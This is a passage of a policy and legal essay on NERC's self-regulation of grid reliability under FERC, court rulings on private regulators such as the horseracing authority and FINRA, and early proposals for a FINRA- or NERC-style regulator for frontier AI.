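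An earlier version of the plan would have merged most of the industry into three voting segments. APPA and TAPS, two groups that represent smaller utilities, objected in their *Letter to MSPP Task Force Regarding Transmission Dependent Utilities* (2025) that this would violate the "balance of interests" that section 215 requires. Many of their members depend on transmission lines that larger companies own, and they did not want those companies' interests to outweigh their own. Householders also depend on these lines but have no voting segment.

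## NERC's record under FERC, 2007 to 2026

FERC cannot edit a reliability standard, and it rarely sends one back. By spring 2025 it had remanded three standards, three of NERC's official interpretations of standards and one definition, according to First and Faugust, two FERC attorneys writing in a personal capacity. But it issued 819 directives about standards between January 2007 and March 2016.

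### Approve now, fix later

When FERC finds a fault in a proposed standard, it usually approves the standard and separately orders NERC to improve it. One commenter objected in 2007 that section 215 contains no "approve but modify" option. FERC answered that it was taking two independent actions, each of which the law allows.

FERC's order on the first 83 standards contained more than 330 directives. In 2008 it approved NERC's first cybersecurity standards and ordered 106 changes to them. NERC had expected to write most standards within 12 months and the complicated ones within 15, but they took 21.7 months on average. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the 2007 directives. By March 2016, however, only 46 of the 819 directives were outstanding.

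A remand from 2020 shows why it is awkward that FERC cannot edit standards itself. NERC wanted to delete two requirements from a standard on how much power equipment can safely carry. FERC agreed with one deletion but thought NERC had not justified the other. Because FERC must remand a standard that it disapproves even in part, it could not accept the first deletion alone and had to send the whole standard back.

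FERC has issued few remands, but its directives show how often it found faults in standards that the industry had already drafted and passed. These directives are public and give reasons, so FERC's disagreements with NERC are much easier to see than the SEC's with FINRA.

### Physical security after Metcalf

On April 16, 2013, gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout. The attack drew little national attention until The Wall Street Journal reported on it in February 2014. At that point NERC had only voluntary guidance on physical attacks.

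In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to write a mandatory standard within 90 days for protecting major substations from attack. NERC's voters passed a draft, NERC filed it in May, and FERC approved it in November. Under the standard, owners of major substations must identify which ones could bring down a larger part of the grid if an attacker destroyed them. They must then assess the threats to those sites, write a security plan, and have an outside reviewer check the work.

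The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC ordered one change to the wording, the removal of "widespread", because NERC had not defined it and owners could read it narrowly. FERC had also proposed letting government authorities add substations to an owner's list but dropped the idea, so owners still make the list. They also choose the reviewer.

The standard is also narrow in that it does little to protect against local outages. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. FERC told NERC to study whether the standard should cover more sites, and NERC concluded in 2023 that this was unnecessary. That conclusion fits section 215, which aims to stop failures from spreading across the grid.

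### Cold weather, 2011 to 2025

In February 2011 freezing weather disabled power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut off customers. NERC began work on a winter standard but dropped it in 2013, after its committee on reliability risks ranked extreme weather a "low priority". The committee thought the outages had only isolated effects and that guidelines were enough. First and Faugust call dropping the standard perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps".

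FERC also erred, because it could have ordered a winter standard at any time, as it did for physical security, but relied on guidelines and training seminars instead. NERC and the power companies were then arguing for a "steady state" of about 100 standards, with fewer new projects and time for companies to get used to the existing rules. Severe cold caused more trouble in 2014 and 2018, but NERC restarted the project only after the 2018 event. A third of the generator owners and operators surveyed for a report on that event still had no provisions for winter.

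Winter Storm Uri struck in February 2021, before NERC had finished its cold weather standards. Generators froze or ran out of gas, and operators in Texas ordered the largest controlled blackout in American history. At least 210 people died, and the state comptroller estimated the economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, 2024).

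NERC filed its first winter rules that June, and FERC approved them in August without asking for changes. The rules required generator owners to prepare a cold-weather plan, inspect their freeze protection every year and train their staff. Companies did not have to comply until April 2023, twelve years after the first outages.

In February 2023, FERC approved a tougher standard that required plant owners to protect their equipment against specified temperatures. The standard had large gaps, and FERC gave NERC a year to close them. Owners could declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons. They had five years to protect existing plants, and the plans they had to write for fixing known weaknesses had no deadline.

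FERC approved NERC's next version in June 2024 but found the exemption still too vague and ordered more changes. In January 2025 NERC's trustees used their special powers over the drafting process to meet FERC's deadline. FERC approved the result, the present standard, that September, 31 months after it had first described the faults in detail.

### Solar, wind and batteries

Solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, as do most modern wind turbines and batteries. An inverter's software can shut the equipment off during a brief disturbance that a conventional generator would keep running through. During a California wildfire in August 2016, faults on transmission lines caused about 1,200 megawatts of solar power, as much as a large power station produces, to disconnect in this way.

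NERC investigated this event and many similar ones and issued guidelines. In October 2023 FERC decided NERC was moving too slowly. In Order 901, it directed NERC to write standards on sharing data, testing computer models, planning the grid and keeping equipment connected through disturbances. The order contained more than 60 directives. FERC set deadlines in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and said all the standards should be in force well before 2030.

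The ride-through standard failed several ballots. Companies disagreed about how far to exempt existing equipment that would be prohibitively expensive to adapt. With the first deadline two months away, NERC's trustees used a procedure that FERC had made NERC adopt after 2010. They held a technical conference, which lowered the approval needed in the next vote from two thirds to 60 percent. NERC revised the draft again, it passed, and NERC filed it on time.

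FERC approved the standard in July 2025. A revised version won 88 percent of the vote a year later, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). Other work has been slower. Texas RE, the regional entity for Texas, listed a 2022 project on detailed simulations of new equipment as "on hold" in August 2026.

### Data centers in 2026

A transmission fault in Virginia in July 2024 caused a voltage disturbance, and dozens of data centers switched to backup power to protect their chips. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026). Such a sudden loss is dangerous because supply and demand must match at all times. Training an AI model can also make a large data center's demand fall by 300 megawatts in moments and then jump back.

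NERC issued an alert to the industry in September 2025. In March 2026, its standards committee started a project on binding rules, aiming to file them by the end of the year, and in May NERC issued a more serious alert. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that target a legal deadline of December 31, because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

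Six days later, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected again. Howland reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) that the grid lost 3,800 megawatts of demand, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026), and in early December it still needed FERC's approval. The project took eight months from start to filing, which is very fast for NERC.

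FERC's deadline helped, but so did the fact that the new standards mainly burden data centers. Winter rules, by contrast, cost existing generator owners money, and those owners had votes. The companies that already run the grid wanted the new standards. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, had urged NERC to hold data centers to requirements like those for generators, and a manager from the American Public Power Association sat on the drafting team. In March the Data Center Coalition would not say whether it supported mandatory standards.

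NERC also made its task easier by narrowing it. In April it proposed to register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). The version that passed raised those thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. It covers only the first "essential actions", and NERC has left further standards for 2027. FERC accepted this two-stage approach and wants a plan for the second stage by March 1.

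The table measures each case from an early, well-documented warning to FERC's approval of the first binding standard that dealt with it.

| | Warning | FERC's order | NERC's filing | FERC's approval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | April 2013 | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2014 | 1 year 7 months |
| Cold weather | February 2011 | None | June 2021 | August 2021 | 10 years 6 months |
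| Inverters (ride-through) | August 2016 | October 2023 | November 2024 | July 2025 | 8 years 11 months |
| Data centers | July 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | Pending | 2 years 5 months so far |

Once FERC issued an order with a deadline, NERC filed a proposed standard within about 13 months, even when the industry was divided. Most of the delay came before the order, while FERC let NERC rely on voluntary measures. FERC's power to order a standard therefore affected speed more than its power to reject one.

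### Penalties and names

According to FERC's website, a regional entity first assesses how much risk a violation posed to the grid, then NERC and later FERC review the penalty. By law, a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC gives each requirement a risk rating, assesses how badly the company violated it, and uses both to calculate the fine.

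Almost every case ends in a settlement. Of the 1,025 violations NERC published in a short spreadsheet format from 2011 to 2020, only 44 had no settlement, according to First and Faugust. FERC has reviewed all the facts of a contested penalty anew only once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 fine.

Many violations bring no fine. In 2009 NERC filed 564 penalties together to clear a backlog of older, mostly minor cases. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 came to $91,000 in total. NERC now records most minimal-risk violations as "compliance exceptions", which carry no penalty if the company fixes the problem. Serious failures can be expensive, though. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a blackout in 2008.

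FERC has insisted on keeping this system transparent. In 2014 NERC proposed to stop publishing compliance exceptions, arguing that accounts of trivial violations helped nobody, but FERC refused. FERC rejected a narrower version of the proposal in 2017, and in 2022 it rejected changes that would have hidden much of NERC's enforcement from FERC itself.

FERC's regulations require a penalty notice to name the violator, with a large exception for security. Since 2020 NERC and FERC have kept filings about violations of the cybersecurity and physical-security standards confidential, because attackers could use them to find weak targets. That concern is sensible while a weakness is still open but less persuasive years after the company has fixed it. The confidentiality also prevents customers from learning whether their own utility neglected its defenses.

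### Has self-regulation outlived its conditions?

Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue that NERC's structure suited an industry that no longer exists. Scholars usually defend self-regulation by saying that the industry has the expertise, its members have reasons to police one another, and its interests match the public's. Power companies roughly met these conditions in the era of regulated monopolies. A utility could recover the cost of a safer grid from its customers, plus a profit. It also had reason to watch its neighbors, since their failures could black out its own territory. When the power failed, regulators knew which company was to blame.

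Competition spread in the 1990s and weakened all this. A generator that sells into a competitive market can't simply add the cost of winter protection to its customers' bills. Responsibility is also harder to trace. After Uri, the chair of the Texas utility commission resigned in a letter that blamed gas companies, their state regulator, generators, network companies, cooperatives, city utilities, the Texas grid operator and the legislature.

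Macey and colleagues concede that expertise remains the best argument for NERC, but they think its members know more about conventional power plants than about batteries, flexible demand and renewable energy. They also say its voting structure favors established companies, which may profit from rules built around the plants they already own. The four cases give these criticisms some support. The industry was slow to accept winter rules that would cost its own members money, and quick to pass rules for data centers. The inverter standards fit less well, because they imposed new duties on newer technologies and the ballots still failed.

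*The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (Klass, Macey and colleagues, 2024) reports that "major disruptions" on the grid rose from fewer than two dozen in 2000 to over 180 in 2020. This is weak evidence against NERC, because storms have become worse and most outages start on local distribution lines, which section 215 puts outside NERC's authority. There is also no federal body that sets reliability standards for the pipelines that supply gas plants, although failures at those plants were a main cause of the blackouts during Winter Storm Uri and during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022.

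It is fairer to judge NERC's standards by whether they prevented the failures they were written to prevent, and First and Faugust offer some evidence that they did. Overgrown trees helped cause the 2003 blackout and several before it, but no contact with trees has set off a cascading failure since the standards became binding. The worst tree-contact incident in that time, in 2007, cut off power to about 40,000 customers. The two major cascading blackouts of the period, in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011, began with human error. First and Faugust admit that luck may explain part of this record.

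The winter rules have a shorter but promising record. Severe cold hit much of the country in January 2024 and again in January 2025, and grid operators did not have to order blackouts either time. The standards were only part of the reason, because both cold spells were less severe than Uri and operators had also learned from earlier storms.

NERC has also made it harder for a ballot to block a standard. In November 2023 FERC approved a rule that lets NERC's trustees order a standard "in extraordinary circumstances" when the usual process fails, even if FERC has not asked for it. This weakens the industry's near-veto over subjects that FERC has ignored. NERC put its larger overhaul of the drafting process out for comment in August 2026, and a ballot on it ran from October 16 to 26, according to Texas RE. NERC has also made concessions to the industry. In 2024 it planned to suspend enforcement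 for a time after certain new standards took effect, partly because companies' fear of penalties was slowing agreement on drafts.

Klass and colleagues want Congress to go further. Their boldest proposals are to have FERC write the standards, with NERC as its technical adviser, or to replace NERC with a public office. At a minimum, they want Congress to let FERC modify a proposed standard instead of returning it to NERC.

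This smaller reform would have helped most with the winter standard of 2023. FERC knew it wanted a deadline for repairs and a tighter exemption, and it could have written both itself after taking comments. The power would not have helped in the decade before Uri, when there was no draft to edit. It is also unclear whether FERC would have used it well on harder engineering questions, such as which old inverters can be adapted at a reasonable cost.

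Letting FERC rewrite standards would also create a problem in Canada, where regulators consider the same text. Canadian regulators would have to adopt American wording that they had no part in drafting, or the two halves of a connected grid would operate under different rules. Congress could limit this problem by letting FERC edit a standard only after NERC had missed a deadline to fix a specific fault.

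## Court rulings on private regulators, 1936 to 2026

FERC cannot edit a reliability standard, which may be a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may get help from private bodies but may not give them government authority without supervising them. In deciding whether supervision is adequate, several courts have asked whether the agency can change what the private body writes.

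Judges disagree about where this doctrine comes from. Some rely on Article I of the Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress, or Article II, which gives executive power to the president. Others rely on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to rescue the coal industry from falling prices and wages. Producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal could set maximum working hours by agreement with representatives of more than half the miners. The agreement bound every producer that had accepted an industry code, including those that had opposed the agreement. Minimum wages were set in a similar way for each district. Producers could refuse the code, but they then paid the full 15 percent tax on their coal, while those that joined got nine tenths of it back.

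The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Part of its reasoning depended on a narrow view of Congress's power over commerce, which the Court soon abandoned. Its reasoning on delegation survives. The Court objected that the law let some producers regulate others, who might be their competitors, and called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". No public official had to approve the agreements on wages and hours.

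Congress tried again in 1937. This time, district boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission and the commission set the prices.

Federal appeals courts later used similar reasoning to uphold the NASD's role in regulating brokers. They relied mainly on the SEC's power to approve the NASD's rules and to write rules of its own.

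### The horseracing authority

In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and antitrust agency, supervises it. Congress copied much of the system from the law on brokers but left out the supervising agency's power to override the private body's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved. When commenters objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's policy choices.

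In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made the private body superior to the agency. The next month, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using words borrowed from the SEC's override power. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since upheld the rulemaking system, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

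Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, explained that the amendment was enough for the Fifth Circuit because a private body may draft rules as long as the agency can second-guess them. The horse owners and trainers who sued argued that the FTC still had to approve any new rule consistent with the existing ones. Duncan answered that the FTC now decides the content of the existing rules, and therefore what a new rule must be consistent with.

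Texas argued that the FTC could edit rules only for limited purposes. Duncan read the amendment's last phrase, "in furtherance of the purposes" of the law, as a broad grant of authority. But that phrase has limits, as the SEC found when it lost *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), a case about shareholders' voting rights.

The challengers also pointed out that a rule could bind them before the FTC had time to edit it. Duncan called this hypothetical because the FTC could delay the rule's effective date. The problem is less hypothetical for FINRA, since many of its rule changes take effect on filing. The SEC can suspend those changes afterward, but nobody in government has to approve them first. A court that required a government decision before any private rule takes effect would likely object to this practice, at least for changes that impose new duties.

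### Who enforces the rules

The appeals courts disagree about the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. The authority and a private contractor can investigate people, issue subpoenas, search barns and impose fines before the FTC gets involved. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left in a trailer. The authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban. An administrative law judge affirmed the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

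The Fifth Circuit held in 2024, and again in June 2026, that these powers are unconstitutional. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. Everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. The Authority can also sue for an injunction without asking the FTC, which cannot review that decision.

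The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority does not have the final say over rulemaking or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC reviews sanctions anew, and the Sixth Circuit thought it could also write rules to limit searches and subpoenas. Duncan thinks such rules could not go far enough, because an agency can't take away powers that a statute gives someone else.

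The Fifth Circuit describes more accurately who enforces the law, but the Sixth Circuit has a good procedural point. The challengers asked the courts to strike down the enforcement provisions in every application, which is hard to justify when the FTC has tools it has not yet tried.

Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government responded on August 28, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority was still enforcing its rules in most racing states in July.

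Duncan distinguished the Authority from FINRA because the SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, revoke FINRA's registration and remove its directors for cause. The FTC has no equivalent powers over the Authority or the people it regulates. Duncan gave weight to the SEC's powers without asking how likely it is to use them, even though revoking FINRA's registration would leave nobody to do FINRA's job. He declined to say whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

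### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. The panel also ordered Alpine to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused the firm of ignoring the order to stop those practices and began an expedited case to expel it. Expulsion in such a case could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

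In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The court thought Alpine would probably win its nondelegation claim, because expulsion would close the firm before any government official had decided it should. Alpine might already be out of business by the time it won at the SEC.

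The ruling was preliminary and covered one kind of penalty. FINRA could continue its hearing, and the court did not decide whether FINRA's enforcement system as a whole is constitutional. Judge Justin Walker dissented in part and would have stopped the hearing too. When Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider its broader arguments, FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that the lower court had not reached several of them or had found that Alpine forfeited them. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

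NERC has less to fear from *Alpine*, because FERC has a month to step in before a penalty takes effect.

### The telephone fund

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the Supreme Court's most recent decision on the doctrine. Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and others. A private nonprofit projects the fund's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what companies pay. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power to raise money and that the FCC had given too much of that power to the nonprofit.

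The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, can review its actions from scratch and can revise its projections. The nonprofit makes no policy and is, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". An agency may ask private parties for recommendations if it keeps the power to decide.

The Court was not troubled that the FCC might barely use that power. Under FCC regulations, the projections count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. This suggests that the similar default for FINRA rules would also survive a challenge, although those rules involve much more policy than cost projections do.

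Neither the Fifth nor the Sixth Circuit changed its mind about horseracing after the ruling. Texas pointed out that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget. Duncan thought this mattered much less than the FTC's control over the rules. The SEC also has no say over FINRA's budget or the choice of its governors. FERC approves NERC's budget but does not choose its trustees.

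### Must the agency be able to edit?

Courts have never had to decide whether the power to reject a private rule is enough without the power to edit it, because the agencies in the leading cases had both powers or neither.

| Private rules | Could the agency refuse them on policy grounds? | Could it edit them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal wages and hours, 1936 | No | No | Struck down |
| Coal prices, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
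| Passenger-train standards, 2013 | Not finally | No | Struck down, then vacated |
| Horseracing, original law | No | No | Struck down |
| Horseracing, amended law | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| Telephone fund, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| NERC standards | Yes | No | Not at issue in these cases |

The Amtrak case is the closest to NERC's situation. A 2008 law told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and a federal agency to jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railroads, which own most of the track. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit objected that the agency could not adopt its own version without Amtrak's agreement. FERC likewise cannot adopt its own version of a standard without NERC. But the 2008 law let an arbitrator settle disagreements and impose standards that the agency opposed, whereas NERC's standards bind companies only if FERC approves them. The Supreme Court vacated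 the D.C. Circuit's decision in 2015 after finding that Amtrak was part of the government.

One can reasonably argue that an agency needs the power to edit a private regulator's rules. An agency that can only accept or reject a rule may have to accept parts it dislikes to get the rest, as FERC did in 2007 when it approved 56 standards that it also wanted improved. Companies then had to follow NERC's choices even where FERC thought them inadequate. The Fifth Circuit also called the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules the "key distinction" between FINRA and the original horseracing system.

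I think the case for approval alone is stronger. The doctrine is meant to stop private people from binding others without a public decision, and FERC makes that decision for every standard. It can also reject a standard as bad policy, which the FTC could not do under the original horseracing law. FERC's usual difficulty is getting NERC to write a strong enough rule, and a missing rule doesn't force anyone to do anything.

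NERC's legal position is weaker once a standard is in force. If FERC changes its mind about a standard, it cannot repeal it alone and has to wait for NERC to propose a replacement. Companies could then remain bound by a policy that the current commissioners reject, and the private body would control when it ends.

If courts decide that FERC's power to approve standards is enough, NERC can continue as it is. If they also require a power to edit, companies could challenge mandatory grid standards that have been in force since 2007. Congress could add that power with one sentence, as it did for horseracing, but FERC could then rewrite text that Canadian regulators also use. Congress might instead let FERC suspend or repeal a standard without rewriting it. That would deal with the outdated standards and leave the drafting to NERC, though a court that required a power to edit might not accept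 it.

### The president and the supervising agency

All these cases treat the supervising agency as the public's representative. Two changes in 2026 affected how well the agencies can play that role.

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from being fired over policy. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case that began when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming misconduct. By six votes to three, the justices ruled on June 29 that a president can fire the leaders of such agencies even where a statute forbids it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

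The decision likely applies to other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Both the SEC and FERC do all three. Congress had expressly limited the president's power to remove FERC's commissioners, and courts had generally assumed such a limit for the SEC even though Congress never wrote one.

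The SEC made the second change itself on September 30, when it adopted a rule that lets one commissioner act for the whole commission if all the others are disqualified from a matter. McRitchie (2026) complains in *SEC Quorum Rule* that the SEC did not invite public comment first. The SEC called the rule a matter of internal organization. In 1995 it had considered letting one commissioner form a quorum but decided this was unnecessary.

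The rule could matter soon because the SEC has few members. No Democrat had served since early 2026, and two of the five seats were vacant. Hester Peirce was due to leave on October 2. Unless she was replaced, only two commissioners would remain, both from the same party, and either could act alone if the other was disqualified. A court upheld the old quorum rule in 1996, when only two commissioners were in office, but McRitchie argues that the court assumed a group would decide together.

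Supporters of presidential control can say these changes make approval more accountable. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that officials whom the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports. A president can no longer blame an independent commission for approving a bad FINRA rule, so voters who dislike the rule know whom to hold responsible.

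A small quorum also has a practical advantage at the SEC. If the staff left a difficult FINRA filing to the commissioners and none of them could vote, it would be approved by default once the deadline passed. A decision by one official would be better than default approval. FERC has the opposite problem, because the law requires three commissioners for a quorum and a proposal is not approved if FERC fails to act. For six months in 2017, FERC had too few members to decide major matters.

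Critics worry that the quality of decisions will suffer, because a commissioner who can be fired for disagreeing with the White House has less reason to resist a rule that the president's allies want. A commissioner acting alone also has no colleagues to persuade and will face no published dissent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in *Slaughter* that the majority was taking power from Congress, which had designed these agencies. She warned that the decision turns the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance" of them, as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

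The loss of minority-party commissioners may matter most for routine FINRA filings. SEC staff approve many of these, and a minority-party commissioner has the most reason to call a staff decision up for review. Without one, the remaining commissioners can still call up staff decisions, but reviews are less likely.

I expect presidential control to make the approving official more accountable for a few prominent rules but less careful in reviewing ordinary ones. A president may notice a dispute over day trading but is unlikely to notice one over how to value an underwriter's pay. The president can now fire an SEC commissioner but not a FINRA governor, and the SEC can remove a governor only for cause.

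### Double deference

Emily Hammond, a law professor, explains in *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (2016) why courts often don't catch an agency's careless review of a private rule. The agency defers to the self-regulatory organization's knowledge of its industry, and a court then defers to the agency's presumed expertise. The court may therefore defer to a private body's judgment that no public official has independently tested.

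The first layer of deference is partly written into law. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, and the SEC must approve any FINRA rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act. The second layer comes from administrative law. Judges generally uphold an agency's factual and policy judgments if they are reasonable and the agency has explained them. Hammond wants courts to review an agency's decision more closely when the agency has relied on an SRO.

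Courts sometimes find that an agency relied too heavily on a private regulator's analysis. In *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the SEC's approval of a plan by the Options Clearing Corporation, a self-regulatory organization that guarantees trades in stock options. Under the plan, the exchanges that owned the corporation would contribute capital and receive dividends in return. The court found that the SEC had accepted the corporation's analysis without checking it, and sent the case back. The SEC rejected the plan in 2019.

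That case reached a court because competitors had money at stake and sued. The SEC also relied heavily on FINRA's own account of its 2026 rule on underwriters' pay, but nobody opposed that rule. A careless approval that harms many small investors slightly may never reach a court, because none of them loses enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court weakened judicial deference to agencies by requiring judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The ruling helps with disputes over what a phrase like "due weight" means, but much less with whether a technical standard is strict enough, the question on which agencies depend most on private experts.

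### Would an AI version be constitutional?

Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that such a regulator would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates in favor of free markets. The argument relies on the Appointments Clause, under which the president appoints senior officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones. FINRA enforces federal law, but its governors and examiners aren't appointed in any of these ways.

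The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horseracing authority in 2026. Duncan applied *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), which treats a corporation as part of the government when the government created it by special law to pursue public goals and has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority is a Delaware corporation that chooses its own board, so it is private and the Appointments Clause does not apply. In 2007, Justice Department lawyers had taken a view closer to Morgan's, but Duncan wrote that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with it.

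Morgan is therefore wrong to treat the matter as settled, though *Slaughter* may encourage the Supreme Court to reconsider who exercises executive power. Congress could avoid the dispute by making an AI standards body openly governmental and having officials appoint its board. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court accepted this arrangement for the board that oversees company auditors but struck down its members' protection from removal.

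Kevin Frazier, who had already warned against using FINRA as a model for AI regulation, takes a more moderate position in the paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority. He cites government's lack of expertise, its slow procedures, and the possibility that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. But he thinks advocates may underestimate both the constitutional barriers and the recurring failures of self-regulation.

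The argument about foreign trust conflicts with the doctrine. A private evaluator with binding powers has to be subordinate to an American agency to satisfy an American court. The more clearly Congress establishes that control, the less independent the evaluator will look to governments in Europe or Asia.

A licensing system like Hadfield and Clark's would face a greater legal risk if Congress made it mandatory. The government would license private regulators, whose detailed requirements would bind developers without an agency approving each requirement. Letting developers choose their regulator might not be enough, since the coal companies of 1935 also had a choice of sorts. Ball's voluntary scheme is safer because a developer that stays out only misses a benefit.

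A body modelled on FINRA would stand the best chance in court if its supervising agency could edit its rules, delay its penalties, bring cases itself and remove its directors. The Fifth Circuit's decision makes the power to bring cases especially important. An AI regulator might want to inspect a developer's computers or demand internal test results, and an agency that only reviewed fines would step in after the search was over.

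### What the Constitution leaves out

The coal-price system of 1937 was constitutional but failed one of the legitimacy tests, independence. Mine owners dominated the boards that proposed minimum prices, and they stood to profit from those prices, which were meant to make customers pay more. Congress had authorized the system, and public officials made the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld it because the federal commission had the power to change any price, whether or not it used that power.

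Due process sets some limit on self-interest among private regulators. The horse owners and trainers argued that the Authority let people regulate their own competitors, but the Fifth Circuit found that the law's conflict-of-interest rules were adequate and that the challengers had not proved any self-dealing. Due process would not necessarily stop an industry from having a majority on a private regulator's board. For example, investors would lose seats under FINRA's proposed board overhaul, but the reasoning in the 1940 coal case would still support it because the SEC would keep all its powers.

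## Proposals to copy the model for AI, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Clark and Hadfield proposed licensed regulators that would compete for clients. Later proposals borrowed more directly from FINRA and NERC, with one private body for the whole industry and one agency overseeing it. These proposals multiplied in 2026, but most included little detail on what the agency could do with a rule it disliked.

### From the power grid to the AI labs

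Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, suggested NERC as a model for AI regulation in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The article appeared soon after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide in July 2024. Covino objected that American policy put duties on the banks and hospitals that use AI but hardly any on the companies that build it. Congress could create an agency to write rules for developers, but Covino expected Republicans and industry lobbyists to block it. A private body seemed easier to get through Congress, since Republicans had recently sponsored a bill to let a nongovernmental regulator write cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the utilities supported it.

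Covino thought the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could grow into an AI version of NERC. A technically competent agency would oversee it, and civil society groups would have a say. The article does not cover who would sit on the board or whether the agency could edit a weak standard. Covino did point out that the grid's self-regulation took decades to develop, a difficulty that later advocates mostly skip. The Forum has existed only since 2023.

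Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a model from finance in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published in Lawfare in April 2026. He argued mainly from competition. A lab that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were racing ahead, and OpenAI had cut its testing time. Labs that agreed among themselves to be more careful could face an antitrust suit. A statute requiring every lab to join one body would bind all the rivals equally and could exempt their cooperation from antitrust law.

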